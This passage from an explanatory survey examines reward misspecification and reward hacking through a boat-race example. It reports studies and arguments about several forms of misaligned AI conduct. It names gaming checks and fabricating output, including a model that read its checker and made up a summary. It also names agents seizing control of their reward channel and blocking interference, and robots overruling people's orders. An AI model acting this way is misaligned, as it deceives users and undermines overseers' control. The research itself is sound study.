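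The main analysis assumes that people can give exact ratings and that the learner knows both the features people care about and their beliefs about each run. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of those features. They show that a broader model can sometimes replace the true one. They suggest building it from large pretrained networks but leave testing this to future work.

### The signal and what it stands for

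OpenAI's boat received its reward from a network that read the score off the screen. A high reward therefore came with both a rise in the game's score and a high reading from the network. As long as the network worked, no race could show which of the two the reward was about.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would, in general, face this ambiguity about its goal. If people send a large reward because the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

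Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the box, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen:

- **The distal model.** The reward equals the number on the box.
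- **The proximal model.** The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No similar test could refute the proximal model, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. An agent that then maximises reward would try to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The magic box makes this a strong example because it removes the separate problem of choosing a good measure. Cohen worries that people will conclude from the boat race that thinking more carefully about the reward would always be enough.

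The argument has six assumptions, and Cohen discusses ways in which most of them could fail:

| Assumption about the agent | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | The task is narrow enough to do well without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of tests | Someone deliberately designs it to plan differently, as Cohen has done |
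| It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model | The intended goal is much simpler to represent, as in chess |
| It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards, so a test costs too much |
| It has some way to gain control of its reward | It can only show text to an operator who is sealed in with it, and its task ends when the operator leaves |
| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Equally capable agents oppose it, though Cohen expects them to cooperate with it |

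In chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated board. An agent that plays only chess would have little reason to consider the second explanation. The same is probably true of an agent that steers a boat in a game and knows nothing outside that game. The argument applies better to agents that already need a detailed model of cameras, computers and people to do their work.

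One of the interviewers, Fin, raised an objection from posts on the Alignment Forum, including Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target". The objection is that training may work like breeding the best-behaved dog from each litter. The dogs get better at their tricks, but they never learn that anyone is selecting them, so they don't want to be selected.

Cohen replied that some agents, such as one that plays a series of unfamiliar games, have to work out new goals as they go. Such an agent must treat some observation as evidence about what it should do, and it could interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls the observation a reward. The reply has less force for an agent that learns a fixed habit in training and never seeks more information about its goal. But it applies well to inverse reward design, where the agent treats what the designer says as evidence about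 its goal.

Cohen sees the same difficulty in learning from human actions. People may act to achieve something in the world, or they may act so that recordings of human-like actions reach the learner. In the boat race, the designer who wrote "score" may have wanted points, or may have wanted the file to contain the word "score". The second reading is silly, but it fits the request equally well. The learner has to rule it out through its prior, and Cohen thinks a bias against such readings is a little more plausible when the learner learns from actions than when it learns from rewards.

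The other interviewer, Luca, suggested training this bias into the agent by sometimes covering the camera and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could keep the proximal model by adding an exception for those cases. But each exception makes the model more complicated, so enough of them might rule it out in practice. Cohen would like people to test this.

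*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* suggests cross-checking as another remedy. Using a reward as evidence is "no magic bullet" against a faulty signal, but an agent can avoid the problem if its data allow enough cross-checking. For example, OpenAI could have compared the network's readings with a person's reading of the same screen. This works well against a broken sensor, but would work less well against an agent that could influence all the sources, because it could make them agree.

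### The preference that is not on the list

Suppose the designer wants the boat to hit nobody and doesn't care about points or winning. The learner has only two candidates, "wants score" and "wants winning". Before each of ten races on the lagoon course, the designer chooses the route with less traffic, which is the loop five times and the finish five times.

With β = 0.2, these ten choices would have a probability of about 13 in a million if the designer wanted to win, and about 2 in a billion if they wanted score. Starting from equal priors, the learner now assigns a probability of 99.99 percent to the designer wanting to win, and it will steer into the next crowded finish. Yet a coin toss would have given these choices more than 70 times the probability that "wants winning" did. The learner doesn't detect this poor fit, because its posterior only compares the candidates with one another.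 Wanting a clean race is not one of the candidates, so its prior is zero and no evidence can raise its probability.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a robot like this can overrule the person. In each round, the person, who knows the true reward, orders an action. The robot infers the reward from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if the person ordered a different one.

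A robot with a correct model of the person can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns to recognise the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the two act identically only when the person never makes mistakes.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked some of the features the person cares about obeyed too rarely and could earn less reward than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually learned the right reward.

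The boat race shows how a missing feature can make a robot disobedient. On the practice course, the designer orders the boat to drift because another boat has capsized ahead. Both of the learner's candidates for what the designer wants rank finishing above drifting, and neither accounts for the capsized boat, so the learner treats the order as a mistake and sails on towards the accident. It also takes the order as some evidence that the designer wants a score rather than a win.

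Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features in a robot that acts on whichever reward makes the person's orders most probable. With the right features, this robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives, because almost any sensible order is the best action under some set of weights. The robot therefore obeys all of its first ten orders and calculates the share it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. If that share is well below one, the robot is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

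The simulated people in these tests followed the noisy-rational model exactly, and no round affected the next. The check can detect a missing feature only if that feature affects the orders. On an empty practice course, for example, a designer who wants a clean race gives the same orders as one who wants to win.

Obedience is a safer fallback for orders than for stated rewards. An order names an action the person has chosen for the present situation, so a robot that obeys will at least stop for the capsized boat. A stated reward also applies in situations the person may never have considered, such as the lagoon.

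Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few. A longer list would help the boat's learner only if someone thought to include collisions, or gave the learner measurements it could use to work out that collisions matter. The learner would also need more evidence to rule out the irrelevant possibilities.

### Preferences that are not settled

So far the designer has always had a definite true reward, even if they express it badly. But real people may have clear preferences only about familiar situations. A designer who asks for points may have been thinking of ordinary races and have no view about a lagoon where the targets keep reappearing.

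What a learner should ask depends on how well designers know their own preferences. Suppose it asks whether the designer wants points, then whether they are sure, and the designer says yes both times. If designers know their true reward, the learner has its answer and should loop to collect points. If they know only what they want in familiar races, the learner should describe less familiar ones and ask whether they would still want the points if the boat never finished or if it caught fire.

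Armstrong and Mindermann give some evidence that people's views of their own values are unsettled. The order of questions in a survey can change how people assess their values. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, take the opposite view. They distinguish two kinds of doubt:

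- *Empirical uncertainty* is not knowing how the world works.
- *Specification uncertainty* is not having had enough time and effort to write down exactly what one has in mind.

The paper attributes all doubt about the true reward to specification uncertainty. It assumes that a designer with enough time could in principle write a program that expresses the designer's preferences. Before starting, the designer doesn't know which program that will be, so many rewards are possible. The paper uses the probabilities of these rewards to judge agents, so they represent the designer's doubt. They can't represent an agent's own beliefs, because those beliefs are part of what is being judged.

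Both views support asking detailed questions, but they differ on what inconsistent answers mean. Suppose the designer would ask for points if shown the loop first and for a win if shown the finish first. On the specification view, at least one answer is a mistake that more thought would correct. If the designer has no settled preference, neither answer has to be a mistake, and the learner helped create the preference by choosing what to show first. An IRD agent cannot represent this second possibility. Given both answers on the lagoon course, it would treat them as noisy reports of one fixed wish and assign an 86 percent probability to the designer wanting to win.

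Marklund and colleagues state their assumption without arguing for it. The assumption suits their purpose, since defining catastrophe requires some fixed standard, but it is less convincing as a description of people.

A learner could fix its target by defining the true reward as the result of a particular process, such as what the designer would say after watching both routes and thinking for a day. But somebody has to choose the process, which would be another normative assumption, and a different choice might give a different answer. Philosophers have suggested several processes, including *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann consider all of these proposals underdefined and disputed.

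### Committing to a single reward

An agent could ignore these doubts and maximise its best guess. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that this becomes dangerous as agents grow more capable. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed once the agent has them. It proves that, in complex environments that meet certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any such reward will produce catastrophic results.

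The argument compares two uninformed agents. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward will rearrange the world to increase that reward, and the result is unlikely to include much that people value. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two levels. Under its conditions, the danger comes from competence, because random or simple behaviour is safe.

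A stated reward avoids catastrophe only if it contains enough information about the true one. The paper measures this as *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. In the boat race, with equal priors and β = 0.2, the designer's choice between "score" and "win" provides no information on the practice course and about 0.66 bits on the lagoon course. One bit would settle which reward is the true one, since the learner has only two candidates. The paper argues that in a complex environment, a safe reward would need an impractically large number of bits, whether people wrote it by hand or a network learned it from their choices.

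An agent that keeps a posterior over reward functions may still fall under this argument. If it averages the candidate rewards once, maximises that average and never updates again, it is pursuing a fixed reward. The argument doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning, but the theorems don't show that such an agent would be safe. It would still need a source for the missing information.

For agents with a fixed reward, the paper recommends limiting capability, and proves that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results. In the boat race, for example, a designer who wants to win but asks for points is better off on the lagoon course with a boat that isn't capable enough to discover the loop.

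## Instructions in ordinary language and today's language models

Most people tell a machine what they want in a sentence, such as "get as many points as you can", rather than writing a reward function. Like a stated reward, the sentence leaves it unclear whether the person wants a high score or a win, and the learner can treat it as evidence of what the person wants.

Sentences have two advantages over reward functions. Anyone can produce them, and a speaker can use them to mention things that are not in view. For example, a designer looking at the practice course could add "and stay out of any lagoons". But a sentence rarely comes with a record of the situations the speaker had in mind, so the learner has to infer those too.

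### Instructions, descriptions and horizons

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this with a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its pattern. A guide who knows these values says one thing to a tourist. The tourist then picks a mushroom from a patch of three, and may go on to other patches alone.

The guide can speak in two ways:

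- An *instruction* names an action, such as "pick the spotted red one". A literal listener picks that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random.
- A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener rules out every set of values that conflicts with this, then favours whichever mushroom looks best under the rest.

How useful a sentence is depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of patches the tourist will visit:

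usefulness = (1/H) × reward in the patch in view + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unseen patch

The guide follows the noisy-rational model and values each sentence by its usefulness. In simulations, instructions worked best when the tourist would visit only the patch in view. Descriptions worked better as the horizon grew to include more patches, because an instruction doesn't help in a patch that lacks the mushroom it names. In one example, a guide with a short horizon directed the tourist to a spotted red mushroom. With a long horizon, the guide described the value of green, a feature that made no difference in the first patch but mattered most in later ones.

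A listener can reason backwards from the sentence to the values, even without knowing the horizon:

P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × sum over horizons H of P(u | w, H) × P(H)

Here u is the sentence and w is a candidate set of values. The form of the sentence helps the listener interpret it, because guides with short horizons tend to give instructions. The instruction "Pick the spotted red one" suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch, so the listener should be slow to conclude that spots are good in general.

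Assuming the wrong horizon can be worse than not reasoning about the speaker at all. In a shorter paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated guides considered only the patch in view. Listeners who assumed a longer horizon generalised too far and earned less in later patches than literal listeners did. This is the same mistake as assuming that a designer had the lagoon in mind when they were looking at the practice course. Listeners who inferred the horizon avoided it.

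### "Get as many points as you can" and "points matter"

Suppose the boat's designer speaks just before a practice race, and all later races are on the lagoon course. The designer can ask for points or for a win. A literal boat that hears "points" finishes the practice race and loops in the later ones, while one that hears "win" always finishes. With β = 0.2 and equal priors, the learner's conclusion after a request for points depends on how many races it thinks the designer had in mind:

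| Races the designer has in mind | Posterior for "wants score" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| Very many | 0.89 |

The first and last rows match the earlier results for the practice course and the lagoon course. Varying the horizon gives the cases between them.

The wording can help the learner choose a row. "Points matter" is a description, since it concerns what the designer values and suggests no particular route. "Get as many points as you can" is harder to classify because it is a command but, unlike a strict instruction, names no route. It could apply to any course, but a designer might say it just before a race and mean only "do well in this one".

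Suppose the designer is equally likely to be thinking only of the practice race or only of later races in the lagoon. Suppose also that, when asking for points, designers of the first kind use the command "get as many points as you can" three times out of four, and designers of the second kind use the description "points matter" three times out of four. These proportions are invented. The posterior probability of "wants score" is then 0.61 after the command and 0.80 after the description. A learner that ignored the difference in wording would get the earlier figure of 0.71 in both cases.

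An agent that maximises expected reward would loop after either sentence, but it would have more reason to ask first after the command. A truthful answer would raise its expected reward by about 3.9 after the command and 2.0 after the description. If asking lowered its reward by 3, it would ask only after the command.

### How people expressed preferences in two experiments

Sumers and colleagues tested whether people adapt their language in this way. They recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, choosing instructions or descriptions from drop-down menus. Participants could see each tourist's first patch and how many unseen patches the tourist would visit afterwards (zero, one or three). Nearly everyone used both forms, favouring instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for the rest.

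The researchers then calculated how well different listeners would do in unseen patches after hearing one of these 2,772 sentences. The highest possible average was 1.75 per pick:

| Listener | Average reward in unseen patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the sentence literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a fixed horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

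The listener that inferred the horizon did better than the one that knew it, by a tiny but statistically significant margin. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to participants not following the theory perfectly. Someone may know that a tourist has three more patches to visit and still talk about the one in view, in which case the true horizon is a poor guide to what the speaker was thinking about.

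Participants also exaggerated less than the model predicted. A guide who cares only about the tourist's rewards should sometimes overstate a feature's value, for example by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because this makes the tourist choose them more reliably. Participants regularly chose the true description instead, so their descriptions were more informative than they would have been under the model.

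In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One worker, the customer, received random preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the best of three flights in their own words. In later rounds, the other worker, the assistant, could guess the customer's choice from a new set of three or ask for another description. Both players lost points for a wrong guess. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64" to "anything but american".

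Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it is also the most expensive one. The choice alone suggests that they might like expensive flights. But they called it the JetBlue flight, which suggests that the airline was what mattered. The model of the customer combines both kinds of evidence:

P(words | preferences) = α × P(words chosen to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words chosen to describe the preferences)

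The parameter α controls how much the customer cares about getting this flight booked relative to telling the assistant something it can use again. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5.

They tested the inferred preferences on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Using both kinds of evidence, the model picked the customer's best flight 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent using only the flights people asked for and 57.8 percent using only their descriptions. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would have given 60.2 percent. Descriptions helped most in the early rounds, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences. The flights people asked for became more useful later, since each choice gives some information about every feature.

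The customers in this game described preferences that the researchers had assigned to them, and the evaluation used the games in which the players had communicated best, so real customers may be vaguer. The model also interpreted text with BERT, a 2018 language model far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy reported is a poor guide to how well a machine could do this now. The more lasting result is that people's requests contain evidence about their preferences as well as the action they want.

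### A prompt as a partial statement of intent

Today a person usually states a goal to a language model in a *prompt*, a written request with whatever context they think to include. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) treats the prompt as a stated reward and the user's intent as the true reward. The intent includes everything the user would rule out and why, but the prompt contains only part of it. The prompt leaves out some requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can exploit any of these omissions, much as the CoastRunners boat exploited the gap between scoring points and racing.

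Belenky and colleagues apply an existing classification of how a measure and its purpose can come apart:

- **Regressional.** "Make it fast" usually goes with good engineering, but an agent that pushes speed hard enough may produce code that nobody can maintain.
- **Extremal.** "Maximise test coverage" can lead to tests that run every line of a program but check nothing.
- **Causal.** "Add unit tests" asks for something that accompanies careful programming. Writing the tests does not by itself make the program correct.
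- **Adversarial.** Training for agreeableness may lead a model to go along with an ambiguous request when it should question it.

The lagoon loop most resembles the extremal case, because the boat can collect more than 10 points there only by giving up the win.

Belenky and colleagues suggest asking, for each failure, what the prompt left out that made the exploit the best response. This could help people write better prompts, but an agent reading a prompt needs to know how likely each omission is, which requires a model of how people choose what to write. Better prompts would also do little for an agent that already has enough information to work out the intent but does something else.

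### Missing the goal and failing to serve it

An IRD agent acts on its posterior, so if it becomes confident that the designer wants to win, it tries to win. The method assumes that the agent will serve the wishes it infers. We can't assume this of a language model, because its training may give it detailed information about what people mean and also habits of responding without using that information.

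Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this separation in open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Kwon used messages in which the sender announced having made something, such as a birdhouse. An earlier sentence indicated whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, but the ending was identical in both cases. Kwon trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell the two cases apart just before the model replied.

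In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time at its best layer, even on wordings that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Yet the model offered unrequested feedback in about 35 percent of its replies to people who wanted recognition. When Kwon strengthened a direction in the network's activity that was closely related to the sender's intent, that share fell to 2 percent.

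The probe worked equally well in all six models in the main comparison, but only three had a large gap between intent and behaviour. Those three respected the wish for recognition 57 to 65 percent of the time, and the others 82 to 93 percent. When senders only implied what they wanted, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, the probe was still 87 to 95 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent from the words alone.

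A probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. The intervention is stronger evidence, although Kwon had to search for a layer where it worked, and at full strength it could override an explicit request. The experiment also shows that a model can encode a wish without acting on it, but the competing influence was a habit of giving feedback, not a score.

Evidence about scores comes from tests in which a model can score well without doing what the person wants. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release in 2025. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR found reward hacking, meaning attempts to exploit the scoring, in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. We can't tell from that rate whether o3 had misread the tasks.

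In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models from 2025 more systematically. They built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. For example, a customer service agent could send its rating link only to satisfied customers, and a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. Every model exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

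In one setting, the model had to complete several short tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. It could read the program that checked its work, which tested only whether every answer was present and in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program and made up a summary in the required format. It had noticed the problem and could have reported it, so the made-up summary was not an oversight.

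Other settings are harder to interpret. In one, the prompt includes a multiple-choice question and a note that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. The researchers count choosing that answer as an exploit. But a person who volunteers this information might want the model to use it, just as a designer who knows about the lagoon and still asks for points probably wants points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely took the exploit.

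If models exploit a score because the intention is unclear, stating the intention should stop them. The researchers tried this in two ways:

- **Forbidding the exploit.** They told the model not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploits nearly disappeared in the sales setting. They fell only slightly in two programming settings, where one of the tests expected a wrong answer and the model could pass it by writing code specially for that test.
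- **Offering a way out.** In the three settings with an impossible task, they told the model that it could skip the task or stop. With the missing file, this brought the rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. It worked less well in the programming settings.

Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain some of the behaviour but not all of it. Even the large reductions do not prove that the models had misunderstood, since a direct ban may influence a model more than a wish it could have inferred. The bans also named the exact exploit, which users usually can't do because they don't foresee it, just as the boat's designer didn't foresee the lagoon.

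Two further results count against carelessness as the main cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason through problems, mostly in mathematics and code. This training raised the rate of exploits by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. They also varied how much six models reasoned before acting. All six exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three the difference was within the margin of error.

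Part of the increase after training may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. The trained models also mentioned relevant facts more often, for example that they could score well without knowing what the missing task was. The researchers could not tell whether the earlier models had reasoned the same way without writing it down.

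It is also unclear how far later training can reverse this effect. In the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant tentatively concludes that reinforcement learning for capabilities creates a drive towards reward or approval, which safety training may remove or only mask. Another replies that the biggest question is how much safety training removes the drive and how much it only masks it, but that the drive is "definitely not completely undone".

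### Language models in the boat race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the simplified boat race from the first section. The prompt contained the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. They recorded the stated reward and the true return, which depended on progress around the track. They also explicitly told one model to complete laps, and trained some smaller models on the stated reward.

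| Model | Told to complete laps | Stated reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | No | About 22 | About 0 |

GPT-5-mini looks most like the CoastRunners boat. In one run it ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Poor play explains this at least as well as reward hacking, which is how Çağatan and Zhao describe it. GPT-5-mini wasn't trading winning for points, because it gave up the race and also earned less than half the stated reward of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out the task from the grid and completed laps.

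Stating the goal improved Qwen3-235B-Instruct on both measures but still left it far behind the Thinking model, which had not been told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that an unclear prompt was not the main problem. The Instruct model's shortfall could come from weaker planning, since it also remained well behind on the stated reward.

The trained models are a clearer case of a score replacing a goal. They learned the familiar exploit of stepping on and off one arrow tile, which earned about 22 points. But completing laps earned the Thinking model about 24, so the exploit was not the best way to maximize the stated reward. The models found the exploit first, and training reinforced it before they had ever tried a lap. In a second grid with a similar shortcut, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Understanding the designer's wishes better would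 not have helped these models unless it had led them to try something else.

A model can also score well because it misunderstands the task. Another grid contains a tile that may switch the agent off, and the true return rewards agents that do not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well there, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it. So whether a model's behaviour matches the intent does not establish whether the model inferred that intent.

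### The stated goal as part of the training signal

During training, the prompt also affects what a model learns from the answers that follow it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate flawed answers, but changed the prompts to include a request for the flaw. They then tested the models with prompts without that request.

In the main experiment, Qwen-2-7B learned from programming solutions that passed a visible test by writing in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Some copies were trained with ordinary requests, and others with requests for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. On ordinary requests afterwards, the second group cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four wordings of the request to cheat, the models solved more problems than before training, even though every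 solution they had imitated was a cheat. Adding unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

The method also worked in three other settings:

- **Restaurant reviews.** The training data gave high ratings only to reviews that mentioned ambience. Models learned this false pattern less strongly when the prompt told them to rate such reviews higher.
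- **Mathematics.** The user's proposed answer was always correct in training, so models learned to agree with users. Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced this tendency.
- **Online arguments.** Models learned from about 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies. Four of five prompts that asked for abuse made later replies less abusive than training normally and asking for civility afterwards.

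The boat race suggests why this might work. Suppose a model in training sees an example of a boat looping in the lagoon, and two policies could explain it. One does whatever the prompt asks, and the other collects points regardless of the prompt. If the prompt asked for a win, then by the earlier lagoon calculation, this one example makes the second policy 89 percent likely. If the prompt asked for points, both policies would be equally likely to loop, so each would stay at 50 percent.

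This is only an analogy, because training a network is not a Bayesian calculation. But it fits the failure of unrelated instructions, since a loop written after a request to avoid C# is still a loop nobody asked for. It also fits the finding that the prompts best at eliciting the bad behaviour before training tended to be the best at preventing it afterwards. In the four cases where the researchers could measure this relationship, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

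A mismatch between the stated goal and the reward may therefore do harm beyond the task itself. If a prompt asks for a working program and the reward accepts a cheat, the model learns that ignoring the request was rewarded. Changing the prompt to ask for the cheat removes that lesson, though it doesn't improve the reward. But the developer has to know which flaw to name, and small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues tested the technique only with imitation and left reinforcement learning to future work.

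*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. Models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned on other tests, while those that never learned to hack did not. When training prompts presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that had never hacked.

The researchers also tried to teach a model to believe that exploiting the reward was acceptable, by first training it on artificial documents that supported this idea. The model then endorsed the idea far more often, including in debates and under adversarial questioning, and described its own hacks more favourably. But learning to exploit the reward still caused misalignment to spread to its behaviour elsewhere. Putting the permission in the training prompts did stop this spread.
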